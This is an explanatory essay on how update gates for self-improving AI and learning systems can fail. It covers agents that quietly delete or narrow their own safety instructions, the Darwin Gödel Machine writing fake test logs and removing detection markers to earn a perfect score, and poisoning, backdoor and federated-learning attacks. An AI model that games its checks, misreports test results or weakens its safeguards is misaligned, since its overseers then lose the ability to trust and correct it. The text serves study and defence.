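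The impossibility theorem matters little for a retrained spam filter, which can't run the gate. It is more relevant to agents that rewrite their own code, but even for them it shows only that some candidate defeats each gate, not how often one would turn up.

### What a time limit restores and what it hides

A gate can be exact if it instead scores each program only on what the program does within $T$ steps, and considers a fixed number of proposals. It can then run every proposal for $T$ steps and pick one that scores higher than the incumbent, if any does. The candidate $q$ is no longer a problem because running the gate takes more than $T$ steps, so $q$ can't finish in time and scores 0.

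These decisions are correct for the limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of updates in which this happens every time. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time (measured score) | Tasks solved too late to count | Tasks failed | All tasks solved (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
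| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With each update, the system gets faster at one task and loses another. The gate measures the gain but not the loss, because the lost task was already too slow to count. The example works without an attacker or a program that refers to itself.

The paper's remedy is to rescore the system from time to time with a longer limit. This works if the new limit is long enough for the slow tasks to finish. As with bio-creep, comparing each version only with the previous one would understate the loss. After five updates, it would show one lost task instead of five.

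### How few updates a fixed total risk allows

Scrivens studies a different limit, which applies to gates that predict from a candidate's features whether it is safe. Suppose such a gate gives each candidate a score. The scores of unsafe candidates follow a bell curve, and those of safe candidates follow the same curve shifted up by $\Delta$ standard deviations, called the separation. The gate accepts every candidate above some threshold. If the threshold lets through a share $\delta$ of unsafe candidates, the share of safe ones it lets through is

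$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. No other rule based on the same features can accept more safe candidates at the same risk.

Now take a million steps, a separation of 1 and a total risk of 1. This total means that, if every candidate were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average. Dividing the risk equally is best, so each step gets $\delta = 10^{-6}$. From tables of the bell curve, $\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6})$ is about −4.753. Adding 1 gives −3.753, and the share of the curve below that point is about 0.0000872. The expected number of acceptances is then

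$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0000872 \approx 87,$$

even if every candidate is safe. The next table shows how slowly the number grows with the length of the run.

| Steps | Unsafe candidates accepted per step | Safe candidates accepted per step | Expected acceptances if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

A total risk of 1 is also a loose limit. If the provider allowed 5%, as in the earlier examples, the gate would accept only about 8 safe candidates in a million.

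Scrivens proves that even if the system runs forever, the expected number of acceptances is finite if the permitted risk falls as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1. The share of safe candidates accepted at step $n$ is at most a constant times $\delta_n^\beta$, where $\delta_n$ is the permitted risk and $\beta$ is a number below 1. If $\delta_n$ is $1/n^2$ and $\beta$ is 2/3, this bound shrinks like $1/n^{4/3}$, which has a finite sum. If an error budget $\delta$ is divided into shares of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, the shares also fall like $1/k^2$.

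Scrivens acknowledges that this result does not hold for some slower schedules. A risk of $1/(n \ln^2 n)$ per step has a finite total but falls slowly enough that the best classifier can keep accepting safe updates indefinitely. The limit for a run of fixed length still applies, so a million steps would yield at most 87 acceptances under any schedule.

Both results assume a fixed separation, but a gate based on trials can change it. Quadrupling the number of independent trials halves the random variation in the average result, which doubles the separation. At a separation of 2, the limit for a million steps rises from 87 to about 2,950, and at 3, it is about 39,800. More evidence for each update therefore raises the limit, and it also helps against alpha-death. The limit is severe where the features are fixed and uninformative. Scrivens cites measurements from three physical systems in which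 the separation was below 0.1, and at that level the gate would accept fewer than two safe candidates in a million.

### How far verifiers escape the limit

Scrivens contrasts the 87 acceptances with 500,000 for a ball verifier and concludes that self-improving systems need verification instead of classification. His paper is a single-author preprint, and much of the supporting evidence is in a companion paper.

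The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of all safe candidates. The measured rates were 28.6% for a controller with 240 parameters and 35.2% for the language model GPT-2, which would give 286,000 and 352,000 acceptances, still thousands of times more than 87. But the rate depends heavily on the size of the proposed changes, since a verifier accepts nearly all changes that are small enough. Accepted changes also have to be safe but don't have to be beneficial. If the ball stays centred on the original version, all 286,000 accepted versions lie within the same short distance of it. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much the system has learned.

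The two kinds of gate also differ less than they seem to. A ball verifier is itself a yes-or-no rule based on one feature of the candidate, its distance from the original. The limit does not apply to it because the ball is known to contain no unsafe candidates, whereas the theorem assumes that safe and unsafe candidates overlap everywhere. Scrivens himself exempts systems that confine updates to a region verified in advance, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do with their box.

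In the GPT-2 experiment, nobody had proved that the region was safe. Scrivens trained 147,456 added parameters and defined a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. That gave a margin of 16.31. He estimated the sensitivity at 0.168 by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five, but a direction he didn't try could still have a higher sensitivity.

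Dividing the margin by this sensitivity estimate gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the parameter vector, so the reported value is 2.53. The experiment therefore tested a much smaller ball than the formula allows. All 50 versions sampled inside that ball were safe, but this is statistical evidence, compatible with an unsafe share of nearly 6%. Of the 100 versions outside it, 8 were unsafe, all more than about 3.8 units from the centre. If any of those 8 were within 97 units, the sensitivity estimate was too low, and the formula without the cap would have accepted an unsafe version.

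Scrivens also derives sensitivity limits mathematically instead of estimating them, but these limits allow much less change. By his calculation, GPT-2 could take about 3.5 training steps within the permitted region, and a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B (about 7 billion parameters) could take 2.3. Engineers would then have to verify a new version before training could continue.

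## Harm that an accepted update can do unnoticed

A proof covers only the property it states, and a test covers only what it measures. The mail provider's new filter can pass even if it is worse at spotting forged bank messages, if those are too rare to affect the overall results. Raising the required confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes it less likely that the measured gain is luck, but gives the provider no more information about forged bank messages. OpenAI's 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users passed in this way. The theorem on time limits describes an extreme case, in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Luo and colleagues warn that a robot's automatic check for a successful grasp can miss whatever its sensors don't register, and that training on the results then reinforces the error.

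### Safeguards that cover for each other

A loss of safety can stay hidden even when the gate tests for the harm in question. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, including its safety instructions. If two of those instructions would each prevent the same harm, deleting one has almost no visible effect because the other still works. Acceptance then depends on task success alone, and a safety instruction that slows the agent can seem unnecessary.

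The first of their two test environments was AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agent's notes contain login details, and on some tasks, the traps, the note for the app it needs holds another user's working login. The task never requires that login. An automatic audit records harm if the agent does anything with it beyond logging in, or changes the other user's account. The starting harness has four safeguards:

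- an owner label on every note;
- a credential match, which lets the agent use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own;
- an account check after logging in;
- a general rule to use only the requester's credentials.

In the second environment, OpsSim, the agent clears stale entries for a simulated operations service. The notes on its trap tasks suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. Again there are four safeguards, one of which is an instruction to ask the entry's owner first.

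So and colleagues measured the harm under each of the 16 possible combinations of the four safeguards. They call a harness protected if harm occurs on at most 5% of trap tasks. The table gives some of the AppWorld results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study, and Qwen3-30B, a weaker one.

| Safeguards left | Harm, DeepSeek | Harm, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% | 13.3% |
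| Credential match only | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| General rule only | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| None | 69.2% | 60.0% |

The *remaining redundancy* of a harness is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would push harm above 5%. Under DeepSeek, the starting harness has a remaining redundancy of 2. Harm stays at or below 5% if it loses any one safeguard, but rises to 5.8% if it loses both the owner label and the credential match. A harness with a remaining redundancy of 1 may be just as safe today, but losing a single safeguard could push harm above 5%. At 0, harm is already above 5%.

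### What the gates let through

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of the loops, the proposed update in each round was to delete a randomly chosen remaining safeguard. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Most loops lasted up to eight rounds, and the gate usually compared the incumbent and the candidate on the same 40 tasks, about four of which were traps.

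Four traps are far too few to reveal a deletion that leaves the harness protected. Such a candidate causes harm on at most 5% of trap tasks, so the chance of seeing any new harm in four of them is at most

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%.$$

In AppWorld, the new harm from these deletions averaged 1.6%, which lowers the chance to about 6%. A gate would need about 200 trap tasks to catch a harm rate of 0.8% four times out of five.

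In the AppWorld loops with DeepSeek, deleting a safeguard made little difference to task success. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, while a paired significance test, which ignores ties as PACE does, accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards, while none of the six loops using the paired test ended unprotected. Gates based on task success alone accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected, and none of the 114 trap tasks in those decisions showed new harm.

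Most of the edits that the greedy gate accepted passed by luck. It also accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing, and its final harnesses solved 35.8% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the starting harness. A significance test is the right remedy for such errors, but it slows the loss more than it stops it. When So and colleagues extended the AppWorld loops in a simulation, the paired gate's chance of ending up unprotected was 19% after 64 rounds and 77% after 200. The test also rejected real improvements, accepting an edit that raised task success by 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate.

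### Why more evidence led to more deletions

A significance test no longer protects a safeguard that lowers task success, because deleting the safeguard brings a real gain. To control the size of that gain, So and colleagues varied how often the owner in OpsSim answered the agent's question. If the owner stays silent on 9 of 60 ordinary tasks, an agent that must ask first fails those nine, so the safeguard lowers task success by 15 percentage points. In that setting, the paired gate kept all six harnesses protected with 20 tasks per batch but none with 40.

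The arithmetic of the test explains most of the difference. A candidate that loses no tasks needs five wins to pass, because five straight wins happen by chance 3.1% of the time, while four happen 6.3% of the time, above the 5% limit. A candidate that deletes the instruction wins about 15% of tasks, which is on average three in a batch of 20 and six in a batch of 40. Its chance of getting at least five wins is about 17% with 20 tasks and 74% with 40. In the 40-task loops, the gate accepted six of eight proposals to delete the instruction when that instruction was the last one protecting the harness.

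The smaller batch only makes the deletion less likely, so the perfect record of the 20-task loops was partly luck. A simulation that So and colleagues fixed before the runs had predicted that about two of the six would lose protection. It also predicted how much a safeguard has to lower task success before the paired gate will usually delete it: about 20 points with 20 tasks, 9 with 40 and 3 with 120. In the 40-task runs, none of six harnesses lost protection when the safeguard lowered task success by 3 points, one did at 8 points and all six did at 15. With 120 tasks, five of six lost it at both 3 and 8 points. Those larger batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60, however, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the gate's ten acceptances.

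The test worked as intended in these runs, since it should detect smaller gains as the sample grows. The mistake was using task success alone to decide whether to keep a safety instruction. Adding more traps to the batch helps only where the safeguards don't overlap. In a version of OpsSim with exactly one safeguard against each kind of trap, a gate that refused any candidate showing new harm lost five of six harnesses when traps made up 10% of the batch, and one of six when they made up half. With overlapping safeguards, the same gate accepted all 17 deletions that left the harness protected, even when half the tasks were traps.

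### How the loss turns into harm

Lost redundancy does no damage until something else changes. So and colleagues tested what happens when an operator reuses the finished harness with another model. In one harness, the gate had accepted three deletions after checking every trap task in its batch and finding no new harm. The deletions left only the credential match. On new trap tasks with this harness, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of runs and Qwen3-30B in 57.5%.

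The two models depend on different instructions. For DeepSeek, the owner label and the credential match are interchangeable. The credential match has little effect on Qwen3-30B, which causes as much harm with that safeguard alone as with none. Under Qwen3-30B, final harnesses that kept the owner label and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 89 of 200 for harnesses that had lost the label.

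Qwen3-30B also solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, the harness that failed in 57.5% of runs caused harm in at most 5%. The danger is therefore greatest for an operator who switches to a cheaper model without retesting the harness.

### Ways to keep the redundancy

The next table compares five gates in AppWorld, with six loops for each gate. Every loop started with a remaining redundancy of 2 and used DeepSeek, which also solved the new tasks in the last column.

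| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Final remaining redundancy (average) | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, refusing new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, with 120 extra trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

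The 120 extra runs kept every harness safe under DeepSeek, but five of the six ended with a remaining redundancy of only 1. The fourth gate tests redundancy directly. For a candidate with three safeguards, it removes each safeguard in turn, runs each of the three resulting versions on 30 trap tasks, and accepts the candidate only if all three stay protected. This preserved more safeguards with a similar amount of testing. In OpsSim, under a step limit so tight that safeguards greatly reduced task success, this gate kept every harness protected but lowered success by 35 points. The paired test did best in AppWorld, where safeguards reduced success only slightly, but left four of six harnesses unprotected under OpsSim's tight step limit.

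An operator can also lock the safety instructions so that the agent can't edit them. In OpsSim, locking only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six harnesses protected and lowered success by 5 points. But the operator has to know in advance which instruction matters, and the agent can still add new text that works against the locked text. In AppWorld, one agent with locked safety rules added a tip elsewhere in its harness that discouraged extra account checks.

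Agents that could freely rewrite their instructions seldom deleted a safeguard. Instead they narrowed it, for example by having the agent check the account only when it already doubted whose login it was using. Seven of the ten accepted edits to safety instructions in these loops relaxed a check. The gate that removes safeguards one at a time allowed the credential match to weaken in all three of its free-rewriting loops, because it tests whole safeguards and not their wording.

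So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times without modification. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but two of them turned the template for the notes into an instruction to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the credential rules, and no harm occurred. Under Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, while the starting harness caused none in 80. With so few runs, these results are only case histories, but they include a harmful addition that locking the credential rules would not have blocked.

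The study doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use lose safeguards this way. It covers two simulated environments with one kind of harm each, and the researchers made most of the deletions themselves. Strong models also avoid some harms without being told to. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues removed the instruction to ask the customer before making changes, but DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made.

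The researchers registered 177 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 (28%) failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held, and none of the other 7 showed an effect in the opposite direction. In three of those the effect was smaller than predicted, in two it was larger, and in two a gate that checked for harm did worse than expected. The researchers proposed that luck drives the greedy gate's deletions after an earlier prediction had failed, so that explanation needs a new test more than the batch-size result does.

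### Gains that hide newly broken cases

As in the SAGE experiments, a rising total score can hide cases that an update has broken. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the models' labels, they found no changes by the same criteria.

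Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score on an instruction-following test by 1.9 points. Of the 300 prompts in the test, the newer model did reliably better on about 34 and reliably worse on 25. A business whose work resembles those 25 prompts would have got clearly worse results after the upgrade.

The same thing happens when only the prompt changes. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise the prompt of a smaller model that answered 49 questions about hearsay evidence. The revised prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine, so the score fell by only one question even though 17 answers changed. Some of these changes may be random, since Mitra and Mahmud did not repeat each question many times as Xu and Wu did.

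*AgentDevel* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' updates like software releases, makes newly broken cases the main risk its gate checks for. But refusing every update that breaks something would be too strict. It would have blocked all three upgrades that Xu and Wu studied (the third goes directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol), since each made the answers to at least 4% of the questions reliably worse on every test. The provider instead has to include the cases that must not break in its protected tasks. It can't rely on a general warning sign to identify the answers an upgrade will spoil, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found none. Refusal may also be only temporary, because companies that sell access to models eventually retire the old ones.

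### Updates that are harmful only together

Two updates that are each harmless alone can do damage together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised people. Another update, to the agent's memory, adds a bank account to the list that this group may use. Either change is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

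To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates that no attacker had designed. They ran an agent on the same request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They considered a pair only if the first three runs were safe and neither update on its own made the agent less useful.

| Benchmark | Harmful pairs | Harmful triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
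| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

That makes 43 pairs and 18 triples. In each triple, every update was safe on its own, and so was every pair. The rates differ widely because the benchmarks pair updates in different ways, so none is an estimate for agents in ordinary use.

A gate that tests the whole candidate tests the second update together with the first, which is already part of the harness. But it will reveal the problem only if one of its tasks uses both. If no test task has Bob asking about that account, the combination passes, and the problem can surface only when a real request uses both updates.

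Checking every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. Suppose a harness has $n$ stored items of each of three kinds: memories, instructions and tools. The number of combinations that mix kinds is

$$3n^2 + n^3,$$

which is 1,300 for ten items of each kind and 1.03 million for a hundred. One more item adds 120 combinations in the first case and 10,200 in the second. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of the items likely to interact and check a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. In their experiments, this left harmful combinations in at most 1.27% of cases and required a check on 20% to 34% of the agent's actions. The update gate then no longer has to foresee every combination, but the agent needs a second gate in front of its actions.

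### When the measurement itself stops working

A candidate may behave well only during the test, because models can often tell when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this ability the blind spot of any behavioural measurement. An update can also disable the measurement. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and evaluates the new versions by test scores instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine requires.

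*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it built with a university laboratory, reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log of software tests it had never run, and later read the log as evidence that its code had passed. The developers asked the system to fix this fault. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the technical paper, explains how they scored the attempts. Their software inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. A detector searched for those markers in the text the model wrote itself, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool's output.

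One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found none in its text, and the version was scored as if it had fixed the problem. The developers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. They discovered this case by reading the archive that records every change to the agent's code.

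Hiding the detector was not enough because the agent could still edit the logging that the detector depended on. A gate could guard against this by first checking that the markers appear in the record of real tool use. If they don't, the evidence is missing and the gate should defer.

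## How attackers exploit each default

The Darwin Gödel Machine disabled its own detector without anyone intending it to. An attacker may mislead or disable a check on purpose, and can choose a method that suits the gate's default. A spammer who wants to get past the mail provider's filter can try to get a worse filter through the gate's test. If the gate fails open, he only has to stop the test from running. If it fails closed, he can try to have good filters refused, so the provider keeps an old one that spammers can already fool.

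### Poisoned training mail

The provider trains its filter on mail from outsiders, so a spammer can supply some of the training data. Researchers call this poisoning, and attackers can poison an agent's stored notes in a similar way. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in genuine mail. The attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns these messages as spam, which raises the spam scores of all those words. When such messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of genuine mail.

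Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter may learn from it:

1. Draw 20 messages at random for training and 50 for validation.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the message under test.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five random draws, average the results, and discard the message if it does significant harm.

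Each attack message lowered the number of genuine messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam lowered it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those figures flagged every attack message and no ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It used 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven attack versions.

RONI is a fail-open rule because the filter learns from a message unless the test shows clear harm. A fail-closed version would require evidence that each message is harmless. Fifty validation messages are too few to provide that evidence, so the filter would learn from almost nothing.

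RONI also misses a narrower attack that Nelson and colleagues tried. The attacker wants to block one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. When the attacker sent 300 such messages, guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targeted emails. RONI runs its test before the bid arrives, so the validation messages don't include the bid, and the attack may have no visible effect on them.

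### Backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *BadNets* (2017) describes a network that reads US street signs and mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carries a special sticker. Such a network can perform as well as the best available on the user's own validation images, because none of them shows the sticker. When the network was retrained for another task, the backdoor partly survived, and the sticker still lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

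RONI rejects only data that lower validation accuracy, so data that plant such a backdoor can pass. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI and a variant that takes the attacker's target into account. The variant caught more of the attack examples that did little measurable harm, but both missed most of them. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can respond by crafting examples whose measurable harm is even smaller.

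A gate could test for the backdoor by including inputs that contain the trigger. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) recommends this, and calls monitoring based only on ordinary test data "functionally blind" to backdoors. But the defender has to know or guess the trigger. The mail provider can test whether a particular phrase gets spam through the filter, but it can't test every phrase.

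### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker does not need to control a substantial share of the training data, so a larger data set does not offer protection. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

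Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data made models of every size tested write gibberish after a trigger and normal text without it. Adding 100 did not work. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

A proportional limit therefore becomes looser as the data set grows. Suppose a developer lets no outside source supply more than 0.1% of the training text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, one source could supply about 7,100 documents to the smallest model, which trained on some 12 billion tokens, and about 155,000 to the largest, which trained on 260 billion. The attacker needs roughly 250 for either model.

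Spot checks have the same weakness. If every document were 1,680 tokens long, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A limit on the *number* of documents from each source would not loosen in this way, but an attacker who controlled several sources could still get around it.

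Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a finished model further training, which is closer to an ordinary learning update. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as a model trained without the poison.

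These experiments show how easily an attacker can plant a simple backdoor, but not that the backdoor would reach users. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents.

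### Filtering contributions with Krum

In federated learning, the server never sees the training data and has to judge the weight changes that participants send back. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks, reports that Google uses the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for Siri. If the server simply averages the changes, one dishonest participant can control the result. For example, if four honest phones propose changing a weight by 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, a fifth can move the average to 10 by sending 45. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the contributions, such as an average, can tolerate even one participant who can send anything.

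They proposed a rule called Krum, which looks for the contribution with the closest neighbours. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ participants are dishonest. For each contribution, it calculates the squared distance to every other one and adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest. It then adopts the contribution with the lowest total and discards the rest. With five phones and $f = 1$, it adds up the two smallest distances:

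| Contribution | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.6 | 0.09 + 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 45 | 1,883.56 + 1,909.69 | 3,793.25 |

Krum adopts 1.1, and the false contribution has no effect.

This works because the honest phones nearly agree. When their data differ, *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns, Krum may select an attack placed in the middle of the honest contributions as their consensus. Suppose four honest phones would change one weight by 0, 4, 8 and 12 and leave a second weight alone. An attacker sends 6 for the first weight and 3 for the second. His score of 26 is lower than the best honest score of 29, so Krum adopts his contribution, including a change to the second weight that no honest phone proposed. If the honest phones had sent 5.4, 5.8, 6.2 and 6.6 for the first weight, the same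 attack would have failed, with a score of 18.08 against a best honest score of 0.32.

The mathematical guarantee weakens for the same reason. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves, for a slightly altered version of Krum, that the squared distance between the chosen contribution and the honest average is at most

$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the variance of the honest contributions. With 14 participants, 4 of them dishonest, the multiplier is 10. The guarantee is therefore strong when the honest contributions are close together, and permits a large error when they are far apart.

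### Recent tests of Krum

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rules like Krum stop early attacks such as random noise, but later attacks evade them by imitating the statistics of honest contributions. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Krum against seven attacks. In each round, the server received contributions from ten honest and four dishonest participants. The table gives the average accuracy of the trained model on three of the four data sets.

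| Data set | No attack | Random noise | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.0% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) | 78.5% | 78.5% | 4.1% |
| AG News (news articles) | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.2% |

Random noise had no effect, but on EMNIST the most damaging attack left the model almost useless. The two lowest figures come from the three runs out of five that finished, so they may overstate how well Krum performed. Reversing the direction of the contributions, a crude attack and one of the oldest, reduced accuracy on EMNIST to 7.4% in the two runs that finished. The test was harder than usual because it gave more weight to participants whose data the model handled badly, which made the honest contributions differ more in size.

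Krum did better against a backdoor in the aircraft-engine study, where four participants trained a model to predict engine wear. It cut the attack's success rate by an order of magnitude, to 6.4%, and to zero in two of the five runs. Its results against attacks without a trigger varied widely between runs. Krum's guarantee requires at least $2f + 3$ participants, where $f$ is the number who may be dishonest, so four participants are too few to tolerate even one. This minimum matters in medicine because federated projects there typically connect only three to six hospitals, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026).

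Distance is also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. *Fairis* (2026) considers attacks that leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged but make it treat groups of people less equally. The attackers' contributions look normal in size and direction, so the paper argues that the defence has to measure fairness directly.

Krum always selects one of the contributions it receives, even if all of them are bad, so the candidate it produces still has to pass the gate. The server should test the resulting model before it becomes the incumbent, and keep the old one if too few participants have replied for Krum's guarantee to hold.

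### Preventing the check from answering

A fail-open gate adopts a bad update if the attacker can keep the check from returning a result. Web browsers had this weakness for years in how they checked certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. If a thief steals a site's private key, the authority that issued the site's certificate can revoke the certificate before it expires. Each time browsers connected to a site, they used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the authority whether the certificate was still valid.

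The authority's server did not always answer. When it didn't, the browser could either reject the certificate (fail-closed), which Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls "hard fail", or accept it (fail-open), which it calls "soft fail". Browsers generally chose soft fail because OCSP was unreliable. In 2020, more than 7% of checks timed out in Firefox's test version, according to the blog Insufficient Coffee (2020). Hard fail would have blocked all those connections and caused trouble on hotel and airport networks that require a login before giving internet access.

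Soft fail did not protect users under attack, because the browser accepted a certificate whenever the revocation check got no answer. A thief who wants to use a revoked certificate has to intercept the victim's connection, and can then also block the browser's request to the certificate authority. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* calls soft-fail checking pointless for this reason, and reports that Chrome turned OCSP off in 2012.

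Browsers now receive lists of revoked certificates in advance, so they don't have to check each certificate online when they connect. The main difficulty was the size of the lists. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the authorities' full lists take up 300 megabytes, and the list that Google sends to Chrome covers only about 1% of revocations. Feisty Duck's *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* reports that Mozilla first tried to send a complete list in 2020 but failed because even the compressed version was too large. A better storage method reduced it to about 300 kilobytes a day, and Firefox 137 introduced the complete list for desktop users in April 2025. The browser updates its copy every 12 hours. Mozilla announced that it would stop using OCSP for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142, partly because each request revealed which site the user was about to visit.

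The mail provider can similarly keep its test messages and test program on its own machines, where an outsider can't block access to them. It also has less reason to fail open than a browser, which has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to show a page. The provider can usually keep last night's filter for another day.

Making a check more reliable strengthens the case for failing closed, because there are fewer accidental refusals and a missing verdict is more likely to indicate an attack. Suppose the provider's test fails by accident on 7% of nights, and on 1% of nights an attacker plants a bad update and blocks the test. About 13% of the nights without a verdict then involve an attack. If the provider reduces accidental failures to 0.1% of nights, that share rises to about 91%.

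### Holding a system at an old version

An attacker can keep a version with a known weakness in use by blocking the check, because a fail-closed gate then refuses the update. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software securely, calls one form of this an "indefinite freeze attack". The attacker keeps answering the computer's requests for updates with the same old files. The files are genuine and carry valid signatures, so the computer finds nothing to reject and no newer version to install.

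The remedy is for the publisher to sign a statement that names the latest version and expires after a limited time. According to API Evangelist, a catalogue of software standards, this stops an attacker from holding a computer at a vulnerable version simply by withholding updates. Once the statement expires, the computer can detect that something is wrong, even if every file it has received is genuine.

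Expiry can reveal that an update is missing, but it does not deliver it. An early version of The Update Framework acknowledges that an attacker who controls a computer's connection can always block updates, and it aims only at "not allowing an inability to update to go unnoticed". Publishers must also choose how long each statement stays valid. If it is valid for a month, a freeze can go undetected for nearly that long, but if it is valid for an hour, a short server failure will set off an alarm.

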